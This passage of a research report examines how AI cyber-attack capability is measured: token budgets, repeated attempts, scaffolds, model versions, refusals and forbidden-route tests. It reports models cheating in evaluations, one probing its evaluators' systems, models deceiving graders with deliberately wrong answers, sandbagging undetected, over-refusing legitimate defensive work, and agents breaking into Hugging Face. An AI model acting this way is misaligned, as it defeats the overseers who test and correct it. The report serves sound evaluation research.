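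A stage profile is most useful when complete attacks are still failing. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but its average of 16 steps showed that it got well into the attack. If Sol's failures in Zero Energy are counted only as zeros, a reader can't tell whether the model never found a route or stopped just short of the goal.

The profile also helps defenders apply a result to their own situation. A company worried about an attacker who already has a foothold can learn a good deal from Zero Energy, but one worried mainly about entry from the internet needs other evidence. Low evasion scores suggest that active monitoring is worth having, but they don't show how often it would stop a complete attack. Evaluators would have to measure that by rerunning the attack from outside, with defenders who respond.

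## Drawing out what the model can do

If an agent takes over a test network without cheating, it was evidently able to. A failure is harder to interpret. The agent may have lacked the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool, run out of budget, misread its instructions or had bad luck. Evaluators use elicitation to rule out these other explanations.

A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill when the test detects that skill more reliably. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 50% chance of having the skill. If the test detects it in 95% of the models that have it, a failure lowers the probability to about 5%. If the test detects it in only 30% of them, the probability after a failure is still about 41%.

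A model sometimes fails before it reaches the skill being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Developers can also overlook abilities. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a study that tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden abilities, people have sometimes drawn new abilities out of models long after their release. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would have.

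### Tokens, turns and time

Most tests limit an agent's tokens, turns, time or spending. Until recently, raising these limits rarely changed the result, because models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and Irregular gave models much higher limits than usual, with 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Success rates kept rising as the limits increased, especially for models released in November 2025. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

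Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rates, so each further gain of the same size takes about twice as many extra tokens as the last. If each doubling adds five points, for example, raising the budget from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, and the next five take another 20 million. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports the same pattern on two cyber ranges, with no plateau at the budgets tested.

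A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a skilled person a minute, millions on one that would take an hour, and billions on one that would take a week. No model completed the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for a model that could finish the range with a larger budget.

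The token limit also changes estimates of progress. AISI measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimated horizon on narrow cyber tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so horizons doubled in a little over three-fifths of the time they took at the smaller one.

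AISI therefore treats a score that is still rising when the budget runs out as a lower bound, and recommends reporting performance across a range of budgets. This is better than choosing one very large budget, since a curve also shows whether raising the budget has stopped helping. But a flat curve does not prove that the model can do no better, because a missing tool or a poor prompt could hold it back at every budget.

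Irregular proposes another way to choose a limit, based on cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 attempts under each of three limits.

| Average cost of an attempt | Successes out of 20 | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $40 |
| $5 | 5 | $20 |
| $15 | 6 | $50 |

The middle limit is the most economical, but the highest produces one more success. AISI suggests estimating capability at the point of lowest cost to avoid overspending. This helps judge whether an attack would be affordable, but it could miss what a wealthy attacker might achieve. Long runs need not be expensive. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. Most of the expense comes from testing many tasks and repeating each one.

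### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also let a model try the same task several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the formula gives 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A developer could therefore correctly report either 30% or 97% for the same model on the same task. Evaluators call the second measure pass@10.

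By the same arithmetic, a few failures prove little. Ten failures in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 26% per attempt. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

Like retried steps in an attack, attempts at a task are not independent when they fail for the same reason. Suppose a model averages 30% on ten tasks. If it has a 30% chance on each task, ten attempts at each should solve nearly all of them. If it always solves three tasks and never solves the other seven, ten attempts at each will still solve only three. The average on the first attempt is the same in both cases, so evaluators need results from repeated runs on individual tasks to tell these cases apart, and most headline scores leave those out. An agent that keeps notes from earlier failures may also do better than it would with independent attempts.

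Ten short attempts cannot always replace one long one. If a task needs 30 million tokens, a run limited to 10 million cannot succeed, and the formula gives zero for any number of such runs. One long run lets an agent explore and correct its mistakes, while separate short runs give it fresh starts. An evaluator with 100 million tokens has to decide how to divide them, and the best division can differ between tasks.

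Pass@10 is relevant to risk when the attacker can retry. Someone searching source code, or testing an exploit on a private copy of the software, can fail many times unnoticed and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. On a live network, one failed attempt may alert the defenders, so the single-attempt rate is a better guide to the outcome, although an attacker with many possible targets could still try again on another one.

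### Tools, software and feedback

A larger budget helps only if the software around the model, called the scaffold, lets the agent use it. In the experiments with 50 million tokens, AISI added a compaction tool, which helped the models keep track of a long run despite the limit on how much text they could read at once. AISI could not determine precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models. But newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the scaffold does not explain all of the gain.

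Tools can also make a score overstate an agent's ability, because an agent with internet access can look up answers as well as technical documentation. NIST, the US standards institute, reviewed transcripts from Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and found three instances of GPT-5 solving a task by finding a solution online and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so.

Feedback lets an agent find and correct its errors. AISI found that extra computation helped most where agents could run code or test an exploit. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. In *ExploitBench*, an agent can submit any number of exploits and see which of the 16 checks it has passed, but not why it failed the others. A test that allowed only one submission would probably produce lower scores. Allowing unlimited submissions matches the situation of an attacker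 who can practise on a copy of the software.

Some evaluators go further and train the model for the work. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says its agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks through additional training and human expertise. Testing the same models without that preparation would have given a much lower estimate of what a specialist firm could do with them.

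These choices make it hard to compare developers' results. The Frontier Model Forum points out that companies equip their models differently for capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A higher score may therefore reflect better preparation rather than a more capable model.

### One benchmark, three set-ups

Lee and Brumley measured some of these effects in *ExploitBench*. Their main set-up gave every model the same plain scaffold, with no help during the run. In a second set-up, the scaffold coached the model, prompting it to make a submission if it had gone 50 turns without one, to consolidate its progress after three-quarters of its turns, and to continue if it stopped early. A third, used only for GPT-5.5, replaced the plain scaffold with OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex CLI. The table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier in its best of three runs.

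| Model and set-up | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Control outside the sandbox | Code execution | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, plain | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, coached | 32 | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex CLI | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coached | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
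| Mythos Preview, plain | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, coached | 38 | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

At the middle tier, coaching raised GPT-5.5's count from 13 flaws to 22 and lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 16 to 8. An evaluator's conclusion about which model was better would therefore have depended on whether the models were coached.

Technical faults, rather than the prompts, probably caused some of Gemini's decline. The coached runs had about three times as many failures in the connection to the model's provider, and these ended runs early. With coaching, Gemini did not reach the repaired code on 12 flaws, compared with one without coaching, although the task supplied the repair. This is still an elicitation problem, because the faults hid an ability the model had shown elsewhere.

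GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on only one flaw, and only with Codex CLI. In the plain set-up, it had passed every check on that flaw except the last. Codex CLI may have helped it finish, but a single success could also be luck. The evidence that Codex CLI lowers cost is stronger, because it nearly matched coaching at the middle tier for about a seventh of the price.

No single set-up suits every model or every stage of an exploit. With coaching, Mythos Preview got past the sandbox on six more flaws but completed two fewer exploits. Lee and Brumley use the plain set-up for their main results because coaching also tests how well a model follows instructions during a run. That is reasonable for comparing models under fixed conditions. To estimate what an attacker could achieve, an evaluator should try several set-ups and give the most weight to the best one for each model.

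Combining the best results from three set-ups gives GPT-5.5 nine attempts at each flaw, while a model tested in one set-up gets only three, so the results are not directly comparable. Evaluators should equalise the number of attempts or report each set-up separately, as Lee and Brumley do. Differences in set-up also do not fully explain the gap between the two models, since none of the changes brought GPT-5.5 close to the 18 complete exploits that Mythos Preview achieved with the plain scaffold.

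### Choosing the version to test

The result also depends on which of a model's protections are active. Developers can test at least three versions.

| Version | Protections | What the test estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Trained refusals, filters and monitoring | What a user can get from the product |
| Model without external filters | Trained refusals | What the model will do when no outside system intervenes |
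| Helpful-only model | No training to refuse harmful requests | What the model can do |

Anthropic used the middle version for the cyber tests it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect the public product, but kept their safety training. The company says it aimed to measure what the underlying model can do. The tests measure this only in part, because refusals can still hide some of the model's ability. The models did attack in the incidents, but this does not show how often they held back in other runs.

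A helpful-only model largely avoids this problem. However, its score doesn't apply to the public product, where protections may block much of the same work. The developer has also trained the helpful-only model differently, so its abilities may not exactly match those of the public one.

Testing all three versions shows roughly how much each layer of protection does. Suppose that, with the same tools and budget, the helpful-only model solves 60 of 100 tasks, the model without external filters solves 45, and the public product solves 5. Refusals would then account for about 15 of the lost tasks, and filters and monitoring for another 40. These differences apply only under the conditions of the test, and people who work hard to misuse the product might achieve more.

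The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar practice, in which its members often test a model before adding safeguards, again after adding them, and once more close to release. The last test is necessary because further training may have made the model more capable. In the EU, a developer can't assess these risks by considering only the public product, because the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) generally defines a "model" to include its most advanced versions, those with few or no protections, and those in wide use.

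### What the guidance requires

Published guidance advises evaluators to improve a weak set-up before concluding that a model is weak, but recommendations differ on how far to go. METR's *autonomy evals guide* has evaluators examine failures and correct those that a modest improvement to the agent would remove. METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do this within a month. It warns that evaluators may miss a fixable weakness or dismiss a real limitation as fixable. METR wrote the advice for tests of autonomous systems but considers it useful for any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities (METR, 2024). The group has also published research to inform a "safety margin", which it describes as an allowance for later improvements to an agent.

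AISI's protocol puts more emphasis on experimental method. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data separate, and record which changes helped and which did not. AISI also relates elicitation to the attacker. Because groups differ in technical skill, expertise and computing resources, the most intensive set-up is not always the right one. An evaluator testing a claim about novices might use a standard coding agent and simple prompts, while a claim about a state-backed group calls for large budgets and specialist tools.

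In January 2026, NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance for tests with automatic scoring. It covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint document by ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU, builds on NIST's draft. The joint document leaves problems specific to agents to other guidance, although many of its recommendations also apply to agents.

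The Network's most important recommendation is to use separate tasks for tuning the set-up and measuring the result. It suggests two to five tasks for initial exploration, then 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise, evaluators may select a set-up that scored well only by luck. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving each of 20 tasks, whichever of ten prompts it is given. By chance alone, the highest of the ten scores will be about 67% on average. On a fresh set of tasks, the expected score of the winning prompt would be 50%.

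This rule is hard to follow with small cyber benchmarks. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws, so a 20–30% share for the final score would be only 8 to 12 flaws, each worth 8 to 12 percentage points. The Network says that its percentages are only a starting point and that the number of tasks matters more. Evaluators could tune on a different benchmark instead, but the set-up that works best there might not work best on the final test.

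The EU Code has the most demanding standard. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers who sign it must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation and minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers. Their elicitation must also match the abilities of likely attackers and the model's expected use. The Code defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, so following a checklist may not be enough. But it sets no minimum budget or number of attempts, so two developers could reasonably disagree about whether they had met the standard.

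Readers can judge these decisions only if evaluators disclose them. AISI asks evaluators to report their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also asks for the reasoning effort, how evaluators combined repeated attempts, which settings they tried and rejected, and whether safeguards were on or off, and why. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, developers can help show that their results are reproducible by giving elicitation methods securely to the EU's AI Office, so regulators may see details that the public does not.

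Even with full disclosure, evaluators still have to decide how much elicitation is enough. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking when more computation stops increasing what a model can do. This would give evaluators a better reason to stop than reaching the usual limit or running out of funding. They would still have to repeat the check for new models, which tend to make better use of extra computation.

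## Counting refusals

An agent that declines a hacking task produces no flag, crash or exploit, so an automatic grader usually gives it the same zero as an agent that tried and failed. The score therefore misses any hacking ability the agent has but declined to use. A bigger budget or better tools may not reveal that ability, because an agent that refuses never uses them.

Suppose an agent gets 100 tasks. It solves 30, tries and fails at 30, and refuses 40. An evaluator who counts refusals as failures reports 30%. An evaluator who drops the refused tasks reports 30 out of 60, or 50%. An evaluator who assumes nothing about the refused tasks can say only that the agent's capability on this set is between 30%, if it would have failed all 40, and 70%, if it would have solved them all.

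These answers differ only in what they assume about *q*, the share of the refused tasks that the agent would have solved if it had tried. Its capability is:

(30 + 40*q*) / 100

Counting refusals as failures sets *q* to zero, while dropping them sets it to 50%, the agent's success rate on the tasks it attempted. The results don't support either value.

The 30% figure is still useful because it correctly describes what this version of the agent did under the test conditions, but it is misleading as a measure of what the agent can do.

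### When refusals cluster

Dropping refusals would do little harm if the agent refused tasks at random, since the remaining tasks would be a fair sample of the whole set. But suppose half of the 100 tasks test discovery, half test exploitation, and all 40 refusals are on exploitation tasks.

| Tasks | Solved | Failed | Refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
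| 50 discovery tasks | 28 | 22 | 0 | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| 50 exploitation tasks | 2 | 8 | 40 | 4% | 20% | 4–84% |
| All 100 tasks | 30 | 30 | 40 | 30% | 50% | 30–70% |

After the evaluator drops the refusals, 50 of the 60 remaining tasks are discovery tasks, so the overall score of 50% mostly reflects discovery. If the agent's 20% success rate on attempted exploits also held for the refused ones, the agent would have solved eight more tasks, and its overall score would be 38%.

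Even the 38% figure depends on the ten exploitation tasks the agent attempted being typical. The 20% figure is too high if the agent refused the most dangerous tasks and these were also the hardest, and too low if the tasks it refused only sounded alarming and were easy.

Dropping refusals also distorts comparisons between models, because each is then graded on a different set of tasks. A second agent that attempted all 100 tasks and solved 45 would rank below the first agent, which scored 50% but solved 15 fewer tasks.

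The separate scores in the table are better than the overall score because they show that all the uncertainty is in exploitation. But an agent that is better at exploitation than at discovery could still score 56% for discovery and 4% for exploitation. A reader who sees only those two scores could easily conclude that the agent finds flaws well but can hardly exploit them.

### Policies that treat the stages differently

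Developers have reason to permit discovery but refuse exploitation, because defenders need to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic defends its policy for the public version of Fable 5 this way, arguing that defenders gain more from learning what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports. It blocks automatic exploit generation partly because attackers can build exploits from public reports and patches. Its filters sort requests into four risk categories.

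| Request | Category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a flaw that somebody has already identified | Benign | Allow |
| Find a flaw that other models or tools can already find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Find a flaw that other widely available models cannot find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Develop an exploit | High-risk dual use | Block |
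| Develop malware | Prohibited | Block |

A tester who ran the public product on both stages would probably record some discovery and almost no exploitation. This gap would result from Anthropic's policy and would be weak evidence about the model's skill. The policy also affects the discovery score. It blocks the model from finding flaws that other models can't find, so the blocked tasks would mainly be the hardest ones. Dropping those tasks would overstate the model's ability, and counting them as failures would understate it.

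The filters also deliberately block some harmless requests. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The public product's discovery score could therefore fall from one model to the next because the margin widened, even if the newer model is better at finding flaws.

The measured gap between the stages can also depend on who runs the test. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the safeguards on certain Claude models for approved users. Its first tier covers validating reported vulnerabilities, while exploit development requires the second. Only organisations can apply for the second tier, so a researcher working alone could measure a much larger gap than an approved security firm would. Anthropic warns that users in every tier will still have some permitted work refused or blocked, so even an approved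 tester cannot assume that the model really attempted a task it failed.

GPT-5.3-codex refused the first exploit task in Forescout's 2026 tests. A pass-or-fail table of the results would make it look as if the model could find flaws but not exploit them.

### Judging a request by its content

Irregular has published a framework for designing refusal policies, and it helps to explain why refusals tend to increase from one stage to the next. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, rate each request on five parameters:

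- **Offensive action contribution:** how much of the work of an attack the model would do if it complied
- **Offensive risk:** how likely and how severe the harm would be if the user meant to attack
- **Technical complexity:** how much expertise the response would demonstrate
- **Defensive benefit:** how much the response could improve the user's security
- **Expected frequency for legitimate users:** how often ordinary users would make such a request

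The first parameter, the model's contribution to an attack, rises as a request moves from discovery to action. Linder and colleagues rate a scan of private code for common flaws as a minimal contribution. If the user also wants exploits for any flaws found, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the model must then find vulnerable targets and run the exploits against them, it handles nearly the whole attack. Under a policy that limits this contribution, the model would run the scan and refuse the later steps.

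The framework doesn't set the limit. One example policy permits only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, which would block a lot of legitimate work. Others use all five parameters and permit different requests. So two developers could apply the same framework to equally capable models and get very different refusal rates on the same benchmark.

Linder and colleagues also discuss adding a parameter to distinguish helping from acting. An organisation might let a model write code for a user but forbid it from running that code against a system. Under that policy, an agent could build a working exploit and then decline to launch it. A test that gives credit only for a captured flag would give this agent zero, even though it had done most of the skilled work.

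The ratings come from experts, who labelled a set of requests without regard to the user's stated purpose. They then revised the categories by studying pairs of requests that looked alike but seemed to deserve different answers. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a summary of the work, describes the result as a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement. The experts sometimes disagreed, for instance about how much skill a task demanded. The framework also treats each request in isolation, while an agent may take hundreds of steps and refuse at only one. It can help an evaluator anticipate where refusals will occur, but not count the ones that did.

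### How published evaluations handle refusals

*ExploitGym* reduced the problem by running its main experiments under OpenAI's and Anthropic's access programmes for approved security research. These programmes switched off the filters around the models but left trained refusals in place. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks, and GLM-5.1, an openly available model, refused 23. The benchmark counts these refusals as failures, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They published the counts, so readers can work out how much this rule affects the results.

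| Model | Solved | Refused | Refusals as failures | Refusals dropped | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 36 | 6.0% | 6.3% | 6.0–10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 23 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4–3.0% |

GPT-5.4 ranks above GLM-5.1 under every rule. GLM-5.1 could in principle have ranked above some of the stronger models, since solving all 23 tasks it refused would have given it 27 successes, more than Claude Opus 4.6's 15. That is very unlikely, because at GLM-5.1's success rate on the other tasks, its expected number of successes on the 23 is about 0.1.

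Refusals would have mattered far more if Wang and colleagues had tested only public products. With OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks and was the second-best exploiter in the study. When the researchers turned the filters back on and gave the model its usual instructions, the filters stopped it before its first action in 88.2% of runs. In the other runs, it never got past reconnaissance. A stage-by-stage score of the filtered model would have shown a little reconnaissance and no exploitation.

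After the runs end, *ExploitBench* uses a program to search the transcripts for eleven kinds of problem, including "textbook safety refusals". The program flags runs that may need a closer look, but it doesn't change any scores. A refused run therefore stays in the results as a run that achieved nothing.

Lee and Brumley do not report refusals separately. Their audit of 615 runs produced 21 serious findings and 444 moderate ones. The examples they describe, mainly submissions with fixed values, seem to account for all but about 15 of these findings, and none of the examples is a refusal. If the program logged refusals as moderate or serious, it therefore found them in at most about 2% of the runs. But it may have logged them at a lower level. The audit also may not have covered every model, since nine models with three attempts at each of 41 flaws make 1,107 runs.

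ExploitBench takes the best of three runs, which also hides some refusals. If a model refused 40% of the time at random, it would refuse all three attempts at a flaw only 6.4% of the time. But if it always refused a certain kind of flaw, repeating the task would not help, and the refusals would still count as inability.

OpenAI starts from the opposite concern in its safety tests, where a refusal can be the right answer. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes tests of the model without the product's outer safeguards. OpenAI measures both how often the model responds safely to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. A model that refused everything would do very well on the first measure but very badly on the second.

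OpenAI also trained Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. The model's refusal rate may therefore differ between accounts. This could affect outside evaluators in particular, because a long series of hacking tasks can look like misuse.

### Scoring skill and refusal together

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) combines ability and refusal in one score. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan, divide an agent's possible targets into three groups. An agent should always refuse to attack "red" targets, which belong to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport. "Green" targets are obvious exercises, such as capture-the-flag servers, and an agent should always agree to attack them. All other targets are "yellow", and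 whether an agent should attack them depends on context.

An agent cannot reliably check whether a user has permission to test a system. Jones and colleagues therefore want it to refuse requests in the red group, where a mistake could be catastrophic, whatever the user claims. They also want agents to examine the target before deciding, instead of relying on the user's description. They admit that most security work currently falls into the yellow group, so the framework does not settle the most common decisions.

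Their benchmark covers flaws in web applications. In its simplest part, 20 tasks use harmless practice pages, so a refusal is an error. The researchers measure skill in one version of these tasks and refusal in another, then calculate:

utility = proficiency × (1 − refusal rate)

Dividing the published utility by the share of tasks a model did not refuse gives the approximate skill behind each score.

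| Model | Refusal rate | Utility | Implied proficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 87% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | Cannot be calculated |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were about equally skilled, but Gemini's utility was nearly six times as high because it refused much less. Nemotron and GPT-5.2 had almost the same utility, though Nemotron tried nearly everything and failed, while GPT-5.2 refused everything. The formula suits a security team that wants to know how much work it will get from a model, but someone evaluating capability needs to see skill and refusals separately.

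The multiplication also assumes that a model is equally likely to refuse tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. Gemini 3 Flash could solve about 80% of the tasks and accepted 30%. Depending on how much these groups overlap, it could have accepted and solved anywhere from about 10% to 30% of the tasks. Its reported utility of 24% is an estimate within that range.

In a harder part of the benchmark, the researchers' server adds flawed pages to real websites from the red sectors as the agent views them, so the agent should refuse. Six of the eight models refused in at most 5% of these runs, while GPT-5.2 refused in 62% and GPT-5.1 Codex in 21%. Jones and colleagues wanted agents to examine the target first and then refuse, but this happened in only 18 of 800 runs.

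Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every run on the harmless practice pages and none on the real websites. Either result alone would have given a misleading picture of how readily the model refuses. A refusal rate from one benchmark is therefore a poor basis for correcting the capability score from another.

### Defensive work that models refuse

A model may refuse to help defenders even under a policy that favours them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the company Scale AI (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers regard every request as legitimate because the competition authorised the work, but the models refused 12.2% of the requests.

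Refusals clustered strongly by task.

| Defensive task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

These differences make it risky to drop refusals from a score, even when a test contains only defensive work, because the average over the remaining requests would give too much weight to tasks such as log analysis. The refusal rate for vulnerability assessment shows that refusals can lower discovery scores as well as exploitation scores.

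Requests that contained security-sensitive keywords, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5% versus 11.2%). Campbell and colleagues sorted real requests by the words in them, so the two groups may also have differed in what the students wanted, although the paper describes them as equivalent in meaning. Some of the increase could therefore come from the tasks rather than the keywords.

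The keywords also explain only a small share of the refusals. The three percentages imply that about 5% of requests contained them, which would account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues tested this more directly by training programs to predict which requests the models had refused. A program that used a request's overall meaning gave a randomly chosen refused request a higher risk score than a randomly chosen accepted one 83% of the time. A program that used only keywords and statements about permission did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An evaluator therefore could not reliably predict refusals by searching task descriptions for alarming words.

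The study is limited as evidence about current agents because its three models date from 2024 and each conversation consisted of a single request and answer. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to be more serious for agents, because a person notices a refusal and can do the work another way, whereas an agent might skip the step and report that it had finished. A grader who read only the final report would then miss the refusal.

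Scale's study also defines refusal broadly, so its 12.2% figure includes polite deflections and vague answers that avoid useful detail, as well as outright refusals. ExploitBench's program looks only for textbook refusals, and ExploitGym reports cases in which a model declined for safety reasons. A vague answer could therefore count as a refusal in Scale's study and as a failed attempt in either benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7's early stops in ExploitGym are even harder to classify, because they were based on a technical judgement that could be wrong.

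### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A model can also appear to comply while holding back. Panfilov and colleagues found in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* that some models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains subtle, deliberate errors. More capable models did this more convincingly. The tendency varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and the researchers found no clear cause.

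The effect of such an answer on the score depends on the grader. A grader that reads the answer may accept it as harmful help and overstate what the model has provided. All the output monitors that Panfilov and colleagues tested made this mistake. If a grader ran the exploit instead, the exploit would fail, but the result would be recorded as a genuine attempt that failed, so the score would understate the model's ability. Flags and automatic checks protect well against false successes, but not against false failures.

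In the example of 100 tasks, suppose 10 of the 30 failed attempts were deliberately wrong. The evaluator would see 40 refusals and calculate an upper limit of 70%, but the agent might have been able to solve 80% of the tasks. The range from 30% to 70% is therefore reliable only if the agent made an honest attempt at every task it did not openly refuse.

Panfilov and colleagues could reliably detect the deception with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They checked the probes on questions whose answers they could verify. The method requires access to a model's internals, which outside evaluators usually don't have for closed models. The study concerned harmful requests in general, so it doesn't show how often agents deliberately spoil an exploit. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in adversarial tests that pushed Astra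 to evade the company's monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

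## Testing whether an agent uses a forbidden path

An agent can accept a hacking task but decline one way of completing it. For example, it might attack its assigned target but leave alone a nearby server that stores the answers, because that server is out of scope. If the agent does attack the server, it might also exceed its limits in real work. If the agent leaves the server alone, the evaluator still has to find out whether the agent held back or never saw the opportunity.

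### Four outcomes

An agent notices a forbidden route when it finds the route and recognises that the route is out of scope. Scoring noticing and use separately gives four outcomes, since an agent may or may not notice the route and may or may not use it.

| Outcome | What happens in the run | What the run is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | The agent never finds the route | Nothing about how it would treat the route |
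| Noticed and declined | The agent recognises the route as out of scope and leaves it alone | Restraint, under the test's conditions |
| Noticed and used | The agent recognises the route as out of scope and takes it anyway | Willingness to break the task's limits |
| Used without sign of noticing | The agent takes the route, and the record contains no sign that it knew the limits | Either a misunderstanding or recognition that it never wrote down |

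A use rate alone does not separate these outcomes. Leaving aside runs that end in use without any sign of noticing, the use rate is the product of two shares:

use rate = share of runs in which the agent notices the route × share of those runs in which it uses it

Suppose agent A notices the route in 5% of runs and uses it every time, while agent B notices it in every run and uses it 5% of the time. Both have a use rate of 5%. If the route became easier to find, agent A's rate could rise towards 100%, while agent B's would stay at 5%.

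A use rate of zero is even harder to interpret, because an agent that never notices the route never uses it, no matter how often it would have done so had it known about it.

### Cheating in ordinary evaluations

Evaluators can observe agents taking forbidden routes without planting any. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, analyses runs from the institute's own capture-the-flag tasks. The institute defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. AISI had not prompted any model to cheat.

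An AI monitor read the reasoning and actions in each run and looked for attempts. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified. The monitor may still miss some cases, so AISI treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

Every model in the analysis tried to cheat in some runs. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training strongly affect this behaviour, which is a good reason to measure it separately from skill.

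In one test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed because those systems were secure.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview sometimes considered a forbidden action in their written reasoning. In some of these runs they then refrained, and in others they went ahead. AISI quotes examples of both but does not report how often models refrained. Its main figures count attempts to cheat, so they do not distinguish runs in which the model noticed a shortcut and declined it from runs in which it did not notice one.

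The written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the action that the monitor classified as cheating. These runs count as use without sign of noticing. They also make runs without cheating harder to interpret, because a model could presumably also decline a shortcut without writing about it.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often said the rules allowed it. AISI thinks the models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. If so, clearer instructions might prevent some cheating, but they would not stop a model that understands the rules and breaks them anyway.

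### The Hugging Face break-in

The most extensive evidence about agents that recognised a limit and ignored it comes from an accident. In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were working on ExploitGym tasks without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

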